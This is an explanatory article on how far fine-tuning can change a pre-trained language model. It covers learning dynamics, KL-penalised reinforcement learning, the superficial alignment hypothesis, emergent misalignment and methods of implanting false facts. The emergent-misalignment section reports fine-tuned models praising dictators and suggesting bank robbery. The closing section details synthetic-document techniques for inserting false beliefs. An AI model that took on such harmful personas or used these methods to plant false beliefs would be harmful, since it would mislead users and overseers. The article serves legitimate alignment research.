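# How far fine-tuning can change a pre-trained language model, and when it must be retrained from scratch

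## How pre-training and fine-tuning change a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it returns a probability for every token that could come next. Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, by far the longer stage, they train the network on a corpus of trillions of tokens from web pages, code and scientific papers. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training, which covers everything after that, turns the base model into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset.

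Most of a model's knowledge and many of its habits come from pre-training. These habits include which opinions it voices by default, what year it assumes it is, and how it continues a sentence about AI systems. A developer can try to correct a habit with a short round of fine-tuning, or can change the corpus and retrain from random weights. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the compute. Sometimes it works surprisingly well, and sometimes it only hides the old habit. Some simple arithmetic about training explains much of this.

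### The loss and the gradient step

The last layer of the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of one half costs 0.69, one in a hundred costs 4.6, and only certainty costs nothing. The training software then computes the gradient, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's billions of weights, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

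new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. Pre-training repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times or more. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers, using the same loss and update rule. It differs from pre-training only in the data, the number of steps and the step size.

How hard does one example push? Write the loss for the correct token t as −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and differentiate it with respect to any score. The second term gives that token's predicted probability, and the first subtracts one if the token is the correct one:

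∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others

The gradient on the scores is the prediction minus the target. Suppose a model assigns probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a vocabulary of three tokens, and the text continues with the third. The gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), and a step against it lowers the first two scores and raises the third. Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats this difference as a force and tracks its effect over a training run.

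The force weakens as the model fits its examples. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the force is down to 0.01, and further passes over the same data barely change the model. Ren shows the effect in a small classification experiment that includes a mislabelled example. The network's prediction for that example first moves towards the true class, because similar, correctly labelled examples pull it there. The prediction turns towards the wrong label only after the network has fitted those similar examples and their pull has faded.

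The force also acts directly only on the contexts in the training data. Every other context changes because the same weights serve all of them. For a small step on one example u, Ren approximates the change in the log-probabilities for another input o as

Δ log p(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o,u) · G(u)

G is the prediction minus the target. K measures how similarly the two inputs depend on the model's weights, and A keeps the probabilities summing to one. Ren illustrates the equation with images of handwritten digits. One deliberately large training step on a "4" raised the probability of the answer "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, and barely changed the predictions for an image of a 0. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, applies the same equation to language models, but only for the first token of an answer, to keep the calculation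 manageable.

A developer controls G by choosing the training examples, but pre-training has largely shaped K, and nobody sets it directly. For example, fine-tuning a model on English questions may or may not change its answers in French. The training loss doesn't measure this change because the training examples contain no French. Researchers call such situations off-distribution, and most disputes about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model concern its behavior in them.

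### How strong is a prior?

The probabilities that a model gives before a round of training are its prior for that round. A convenient scale for them is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability and the probability of everything else. Log-odds suit a softmax because the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores. An answer with a probability of one in a million has log-odds of about −13.8, an answer with a probability of one in ten has log-odds of about −2.2, and even odds are zero. Raising the first answer to even odds therefore takes a shift more than six times as large as raising the second, although their probabilities differ by only about 0.1.

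The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, its overall probability is about one in a million. An answer can therefore be improbable because the model gives one of its words a very low probability, or because the answer is long and specific. These two cases may respond quite differently to training.

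The gradient that raises an answer's log-odds stays strong even when the answer starts out very unlikely. It is 0.999999 for an answer with a probability of one in a million and 0.9 for one with a probability of one in ten. The less likely answer takes longer to learn because its log-odds have further to rise. In the simplest possible model, where the log-odds are the only adjustable number and the learning rate is 0.1, the one-in-a-million answer takes about 150 steps to reach even odds and the one-in-ten answer about 30. Going from even odds to 99% takes about a thousand more steps, because the gradient keeps shrinking as the answer becomes more likely. A real network is far more complicated, but the simple model suggests that training can overturn a very lopsided prior on its own examples fairly quickly, and that it tends to stop with the new answer only modestly ahead. In the one-in-a-million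 case, the old answer starts 13.8 ahead in log-odds, and the new one is 4.6 ahead when it reaches 99%.

A prior's strength depends both on its log-odds in a single context and on how much training it takes for a change to hold in contexts outside the data used to train it. Two habits might have identical log-odds on a test prompt even if the model learned one from a handful of documents and the other from millions of documents in thousands of different wordings.

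### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for leaving the starting model. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the answers that the new model gives, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. With π₀ for the starting model, r for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise

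average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The best model's probability for each answer y to a prompt x is the starting probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this by differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of each answer and setting the result to zero, which gives log π = log π₀ + r/β + a constant. Subtracting this equation for one answer from the equation for another removes the constant, so the new log-odds between two answers are the old log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β.

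The formula is older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics and control theory and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gave it a Bayesian reading, in which the starting model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior.

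Suppose a developer wants an answer that the starting model gives one time in 1,000, and that this answer earns a reward 1 higher than the alternative. The prior log-odds are −6.9. At β = 0.1, the reward adds 10, which raises the log-odds to +3.1, and the optimal model gives the answer about 96% of the time. At β = 0.2, the reward adds only 5, which raises them to −1.9, and the model gives the answer about 13% of the time. The model gives the answer half the time when β is near 0.145, or near 0.072 if the answer started at one in a million.

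Longer training does not change these figures, because it brings the model closer to an optimum that includes the prior. At that optimum, answers that earn equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had at the start, so a reward for correct arithmetic does not favor one political tone over another in the working.

A developer can always lower β, but doing so carries some risk. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, and a network that cannot represent the ideal solution exactly. Such a network can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, but it is hard for it to learn to spread its probability over all valid answers in the same proportions as the starting model. The paper predicts qualitatively that as β shrinks, the model collapses onto fewer and fewer outputs and loses the base model's variety, even though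 the penalty is meant to preserve it.

A more basic limit is that an answer the model never samples never earns a reward. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so by the formula a large enough reward can lift any answer, but training uses a finite number of attempts. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and settings for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the number of attempts can be checked. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for the smaller reasoning model, which has seven billion weights, ran for 1,400 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight attempts per prompt. That makes about 717,000 answers. A kind of answer with a one-in-a-million chance on every attempt would be expected to appear less than once in the whole run.

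Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem, because the example supplies the answer, no matter how unlikely the model was to produce it. This is partly why developers commonly run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

### What a developer can do, and what it costs

The cheapest intervention is a prompt. It changes no weights, and its effect lasts only while the instruction is in the context.

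LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each large matrix is the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows, the width of the smaller Olmo 3, contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an addition of rank eight needs about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically what such an addition can achieve in a single simplified attention layer (the component with which a network relates tokens to one another). In their model, pre-training affects the later adaptation only through one quantity, which acts as noise in the data used to train the addition. The worse the pre-trained layer has learned the structure common to both tasks, the greater this noise. They also found conditions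 under which the adapted layer scores well on new data without having recovered the true change in the weights.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Reinforcement learning usually does too, and takes more compute per example because the model has to generate its own training text. Midtraining resumes next-token prediction on billions of selected tokens before fine-tuning starts. Retraining from scratch discards the weights and starts over, usually on a different corpus.

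The figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 show how unequal the stages are:

| Stage | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens, run twice and averaged |
| Extension to long documents | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens | 45.2 billion tokens |
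| Preference training | 150,000 pairs of answers | 200,000 pairs of answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,400 steps of 512 answers | 750 steps of 1,024 answers |

Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and widens the gap between their probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning uses about 0.8% as many tokens as pre-training, which is a high share because reasoning examples are long. For the smaller model that answers directly, without writing out its reasoning, it uses 3.4 billion tokens, or about 0.06%. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which tests the idea that post-training mostly brings out what a base model can already do, reports 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data for SmolLM3, another open model, or about 0.5% of its 8 trillion pre-training tokens.

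Fine-tuning takes smaller steps than pre-training, as well as fewer. Pre-training of the smaller Olmo 3 used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Supervised fine-tuning of the reasoning version used 5 × 10⁻⁵, reinforcement learning 1 × 10⁻⁶, and preference training 8 × 10⁻⁸. Batch sizes and methods differ, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the total push on the weights, or gradient pressure, is much smaller after pre-training than during it. It still changes the model's behaviour a surprising amount.

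Post-training accounts for a larger share of time and money than of tokens. Training the larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost roughly $2.75 million at market rates. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine, much of it spent trying different settings and evaluating the results. Ettinger and colleagues later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, which added about 12% of the processor time of the main pre-training run. A developer who wants a different pre-training corpus has to repeat both the 47 days of base-model training and the nine days of post-training.

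The stages overlap more than the table suggests. Olmo 3's midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so its base model had already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. The same is probably true of many other recent base models.

### Persistence and forgetting

Fine-tuning can fail to remove an old behaviour in two ways. The behaviour may persist because the new examples did not cover the contexts in which it appears, because a penalty for changing too much kept the model close to its starting point, or because the model never produced the desired answer and so was never rewarded for it. The behaviour may also disappear and then return with further training, a tendency some researchers call elasticity.

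The opposite failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training succeeds but destroys useful old abilities. Both failures arise because the model's behaviors share weights. The overlap K that spreads a new habit to untrained contexts also spreads damage to them, and a single training run can leave an unwanted habit in place in one language while making the model worse at arithmetic in another.

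How much a model forgets depends on the fine-tuning method. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models, using tasks in instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning scored as well or better on the new task and lost less of the old abilities. Their experiments pointed to the use of on-policy training text, meaning text the model wrote itself, as the reason, rather than the KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a compatible result. In its experiments, forgetting depended on how far the trained model had moved from the base model on the new task, measured in KL divergence. On a set of science questions, two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as two methods that learn from a fixed dataset, but moved the model much less.

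In terms of log-odds, a method that reinforces answers the model already gives will tend to end up close to the starting point. Supervised examples come from outside the model, so training on them can change it a lot just to match wording that is irrelevant to the task. Staying close to the starting point is a disadvantage, however, when the aim is to teach something the base model hardly ever produces. A method that preserves old abilities also tends to preserve old habits, so a developer who wants to keep the abilities and remove the habits has to find a way to separate them. Developers often try replay, which mixes some of the earlier training data into the later stage.

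Forgetting depends on the reward as well as the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the model to the reward-weighted target in the formula above. In a toy case with two clusters of outputs, the desired mixture is the exact optimum if the reward is higher for outputs the starting model underweights and lower for those it overweights. So forgetting is not inherent in the objective. However, a developer would need to know the right mixture in advance and express it as a reward, which is seldom possible for something as broad as a chatbot's abilities.

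### Learning a feature that pre-training left out

Fine-tuning can do more than reweight what pre-training put in place, so learning something new does not always require a new pre-training run. The evidence so far does not show this, but Boursier and Flammarion (2026) prove it in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* for a small network whose hidden units each respond to one direction in the input, called the unit's "feature". The task depends on m + 1 features. Pre-training has supplied m of them perfectly, and the one remaining unit is tiny and points in a random direction.

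Their fine-tuning method trains the output weights much faster than the hidden units (infinitely faster in the mathematical analysis). A hidden unit then turns at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the tiny unit turns quickly while the large pre-trained ones barely turn. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with high probability, the tiny unit converges on the missing feature after a delay proportional to m. The number of examples it needs grows with d, the number of input dimensions, and does not depend on how many features the network already had. Learning all the features from scratch would take a number of examples of order m × d. In this setting, fine-tuning therefore learns the new feature from a dataset that would be too small for a network starting from random weights.

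The theorem requires the features to be at right angles to one another and d to be at least of order m squared, since otherwise the new unit may start in a region from which it converges on a wrong solution. The choice of method matters too. In an experiment with 20 old features, 500 dimensions and 4,000 examples, ordinary full fine-tuning with one learning rate for all layers distorted the old features and did worse on new data. Its training loss also fell to nearly zero, so a developer could not have told it from the good runs by training loss alone. Training only the output weights avoided the distortion but could not learn the missing feature. An explicit penalty on moving the hidden weights did about as well as the two-speed method.

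The theorem applies to a two-layer network with random inputs, which is far simpler than a language model. It also covers only adding a feature that the pre-training data lacked but did not contradict, not overwriting an old habit. It does show that fine-tuning is not strictly limited to what pre-training supplies. The limits are a matter of degree and depend on how many examples the new trait needs, how training distributes its updates across the weights, and how much damage to the old abilities a developer will accept.

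## Small datasets that change behaviour widely

In 2023 developers often turned a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, then using reinforcement learning from human ratings. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of this training a strong base model needs. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote the answers for 200 more themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and took the last 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks.

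Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts, in pairs, with those of the leading chatbots of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52 times as many examples. GPT-4 won most of its comparisons, and these chatbots are now obsolete, but fine-tuning on a thousand examples had produced a model close to the commercial assistants of the time.

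Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that fine-tuning teaches the model which of the many formats it knows to use with people. Some of their smaller experiments fit this well. Adding 30 sample conversations greatly improved the model's handling of long exchanges. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, varied prompts and well-written answers improved the output, but more examples of the same kind did not.

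### Style and skill

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that such comparisons mostly measure style. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer, and scored the results on standard benchmarks. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and the task. Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so accuracy keeps improving beyond a thousand examples. Most formatting errors disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added data.

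They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's answers 0.24% of the time. This seriously weakens the original evidence, which rested on preferences of this kind.

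The hypothesis also concerns knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the model's pre-training data ended, and fine-tuned the model on one simple question about each. They then tested it on harder questions that combined each event with another fact, such as who the father is of the singer whose song topped Spotify's streaming figures for 2023. Accuracy on the harder questions rose from 12% to 37%. In a copy of the model first trained to answer questions in steps, using only older facts, it rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts that the model can reason with, although both copies still invented details about the events.

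The ready-made chat version of Llama-3 performed poorly in this experiment because its post-training had taught it to decline questions about recent events. In this case, removing the habit was harder than filling a gap in pre-training. Attempts to train the habit out, for instance with a higher learning rate, made the model's behaviour worse.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part directly. They froze the Llama 2 base model except for its last matrix, which produces the token scores, and trained a correction to that matrix to match the official chat version's predictions as closely as possible. This correction can change which words the model favours, but not how the earlier layers process the question or compute an answer.

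The correction alone reproduced all of the chat version's improvement on tests of toxic and harmful output. On average it recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. In one problem that required adding pastry costs of $204, $160 and $330, the corrected base model set out the sum much as the chat version did but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The base and chat versions differed most over the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the correction closed nearly all of that gap. Refusing a request depends largely on how the answer begins, which may be why the correction was enough for safety but not for arithmetic.

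### Measuring the change in bits

The disagreement is partly about the word "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces it with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, and it has a version with a model's weights θ and a version without them:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

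C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program that can also use the weights θ

The information a pre-trained model contains about a task is the difference between how long a program must be to perform the task without the model and how long it must be when it can use the model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that access to a pre-trained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from very long to short.

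In the experiments, the programs are Python scripts, and standard software libraries count as part of the computer. A script can contain a prompt with a few worked examples, a set of fine-tuning examples, or a ready-made LoRA adapter. Any text in the script is compressed using the model itself, so a passage with probability p under the model takes about −log₂ p bits. An example with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits. The length of the program therefore depends on both the number of examples and how unlikely they were under the model's prior.

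A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without such help, the three pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The 4,358 bits include the script that runs the model. In prompt-based methods, which tend to give the best results at this length, that script takes 3,704 bits, so the worked examples in the prompt probably take only a few hundred.

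No program the researchers tried made a network that had not been pre-trained perform well. Their best result for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was 1.1% with random weights, against 67.6% with the pre-trained weights. The pre-trained model needed a program of about five million bits (some 625 kilobytes) to reach that score. For SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, scores stopped improving only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. Post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach a model's best score. After it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, and SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

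These lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program. There is also no good way to estimate how long a program would have to be without any model, so the amount of information a model contains about a task has not been measured. The post-training data for both models included training problems from GSM8K and the instruction-following task, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

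The new definition partly answers the earlier objections. A task may need very little information for a score of 78% and much more for the last few points, so continued gains from more data do not refute the hypothesis. Training only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure on mathematics does not show that the model lacked the knowledge. But the hypothesis has also become easier to satisfy, because no principle determines how short a program must be to count as superficial. Whether the gains from reinforcement learning are of the same kind is a separate dispute. The measurements do establish that a few hundred bytes can be enough to make a pre-trained model behave in a way it rarely does by default.

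### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also produce behaviour that nobody wants. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found harmful answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. In a control experiment, the code was nearly identical but the requests said it was for a security course, and the broad harm largely disappeared.

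Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, again with 6,000 questions in each. All the bad-advice datasets made the model broadly harmful, more so than the insecure code did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice made the model slightly more harmful than absurd advice did. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so fine-tuning does not produce it simply by weakening the model's learned refusals.

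*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why training on bad car advice can lead to answers involving bank robbery. Several researchers had proposed the same idea in other forms. To predict text well, a base model has to learn to imitate the many kinds of people and characters in its corpus. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and training makes the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably not a well-meaning helper, and the model already associates that sort of person with other bad conduct.

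A simplified calculation shows how a small dataset can have a large effect. Suppose the model starts by treating a malicious author as 10,000 times less likely than a well-meaning one, and each flawed answer is twice as likely to come from the malicious author. After fourteen such answers, the malicious author is the more likely of the two. Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, but 6,000 examples that all point the same way are so many more than fourteen that the estimate could be far off and the conclusion would still hold. The security-course control also fits this explanation, because a well-meaning author would write the same code if a teacher asked for it. So does a milder case that Marks and colleagues cite, in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states.

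Direct evidence supports part of this account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pre-training text. Ten features strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona", also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also produced broad misalignment, although a reward is a single number with much less detail than a written example. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it.

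Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of the features that cause misalignment in four open models. They searched a million web documents from an open pre-training corpus for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Showing that the stories created the features would require pre-training a model without those stories. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning partly predicts how harmless its answer will be afterwards. In their experiments, which used only LoRA, the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation.

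Nadaf's own results are more mixed. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The model's internal activity differed mostly along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked these directions throughout a later round of harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a developer could keep that behaviour while preventing the wider misalignment. The directions also may not come from pre-training, because the model had already been through post-training.

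The security-course control also failed to replicate in free answers from this smaller model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the security-course version. Nadaf did find the expected contrast in the first training step, which favoured misaligned answers slightly more (about 7%) for the insecure code. This is much weaker support for the persona account than the original control, though the test was not sensitive with rates this low.

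Harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep its characters apart, as well as selecting a different one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish these effects: fine-tune on harmful data while a second training objective preserves the base model's answers in the role of each of its other characters, then check whether the Assistant still turns harmful. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. They add that the features researchers find easiest to interpret may be the ones that post-training reuses, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

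### Why a local change spreads

The persona account concerns which way behaviour shifts. A more general reason to expect a small edit to affect other behaviour is the overlap K, through which training on one input changes the output for another. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues used this overlap to derive a lower bound on how much must change elsewhere, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. To raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent raises the first weight by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. This also raises the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, although the model wasn't trained on that input. A smaller learning rate only increases the number of steps needed to reach the same weights.

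For larger models, let r be the total error that fine-tuning has to correct on its examples, and let σ be the most that the outputs on those examples can change when the weights move by one unit. The weights must then move by at least about r/σ. They move almost entirely within the directions that affect the fine-tuning examples. Let γ be the least that a one-unit move within those directions changes the outputs on some other set of inputs, averaged over the set. The outputs there must change by at least about γr/σ. Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change, and prove that

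spillover ≥ c · (γ · r / σ)²

for some constant c, as long as the weights move little enough for the network to behave almost linearly.

Developers don't seem able to freely reduce how far the weights move, because correcting the errors requires some minimum movement. In experiments with a small attention network, a penalty on moving the weights reduced the movement, but large overlap still produced large spillover. Inputs further from the fine-tuning examples were not less affected either, and in one set of tests they were affected more. To prevent spillover, a training method would have to change the directions in which the weights move or reduce the overlap.

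The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, whereas language models train on cross-entropy, and the bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on very small models. The theorem also shows only that something else will change, and a change in unrelated answers could just as well be harmless. It explains why emergent misalignment might spread beyond code, but not why the model's other answers should become malicious.

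### Traces of narrow training

In real language models, narrow fine-tuning can affect even text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random pieces of text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in the models' internal activity over the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words, or added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text resembling a cake-baking manual.

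The study covered 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, including six with emergent misalignment. An AI agent that could see these results and ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see the results identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by favouring cake in every context, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so when the subject is something else. When they removed the constant shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary web text. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data penalises the bias. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, as few as 4,000 pieces of web text weakened the traces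 considerably, and with equal amounts of each the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. Mixing sometimes weakened the intended training too, as it did with the false facts taught to the smallest Llama model.

Ordinary chat training on many subjects left few or no traces. The effects of typical post-training may therefore spread less widely than those of the narrow datasets in the emergent misalignment experiments, so a developer who wants a contained change has good reason to mix in other data.

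### What a small dataset leaves in place

A small dataset is enough only when the base model is already close to the target behaviour. The model may already have the skill and need only the right format, as with LIMA, or it may have already learned a character that fits the new examples. Where the model started further away, as in mathematics, adding examples kept helping.

The amount of data is a much weaker guide to what happened to the old behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on harmless examples. After 200 of them, they could no longer measure any misalignment. Even harmless examples on unrelated subjects could reverse the effect. The original good behaviour had evidently survived the training on insecure code, since 200 examples could not otherwise have restored it. By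 the same reasoning, those 200 examples probably did not erase the harmful behaviour, and further training may bring it back.

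## Training a model on facts that contradict its pre-training

False facts are a good test of how much fine-tuning can overwrite. Pre-training has already given the model a definite answer, and an experimenter can choose how well established it is. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to insert 24 false claims into language models. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion weights.

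A model can repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth. A deeply believed claim affects the model's answers on related subjects, persists when the model is challenged, and has an internal representation like that of a true statement. Belief here refers only to the model's behaviour and internal activity, not to whether it has convictions as a person does.

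### Three ways to insert a false fact

Prompting was the simplest method. For each claim, Anthropic's Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

The second method, AlphaEdit, edits the weights directly. It looks for a layer that seems to store the fact, then calculates a change to one of that layer's matrices so that the internal representation of "optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. It allows only changes that leave the layer's output on a large sample of other text nearly the same.

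The third method, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. In the baking example, professionals in this world also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific ideas for each kind, writes the documents, and then criticises and revises them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA on the mixture with next-token prediction.

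They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss. The model could then learn to bring up the subject when the tag was present, while still absorbing the content. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the false claim when answering distantly related questions, much like the narrowly trained models whose internal activity revealed their training subject.

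With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of the original description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on indirect ones. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked less well than using new ones when the claim was implausible, such as the claim that most code reviewers skip any code below a comment reading "ignore below". The model affirmed this claim in 80% of open-ended answers after training on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50% after training for the same number of steps on 2,000 repeated ones. Attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference.

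### One false fact through the tests

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the false baking claim affected the model's work on related tasks. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

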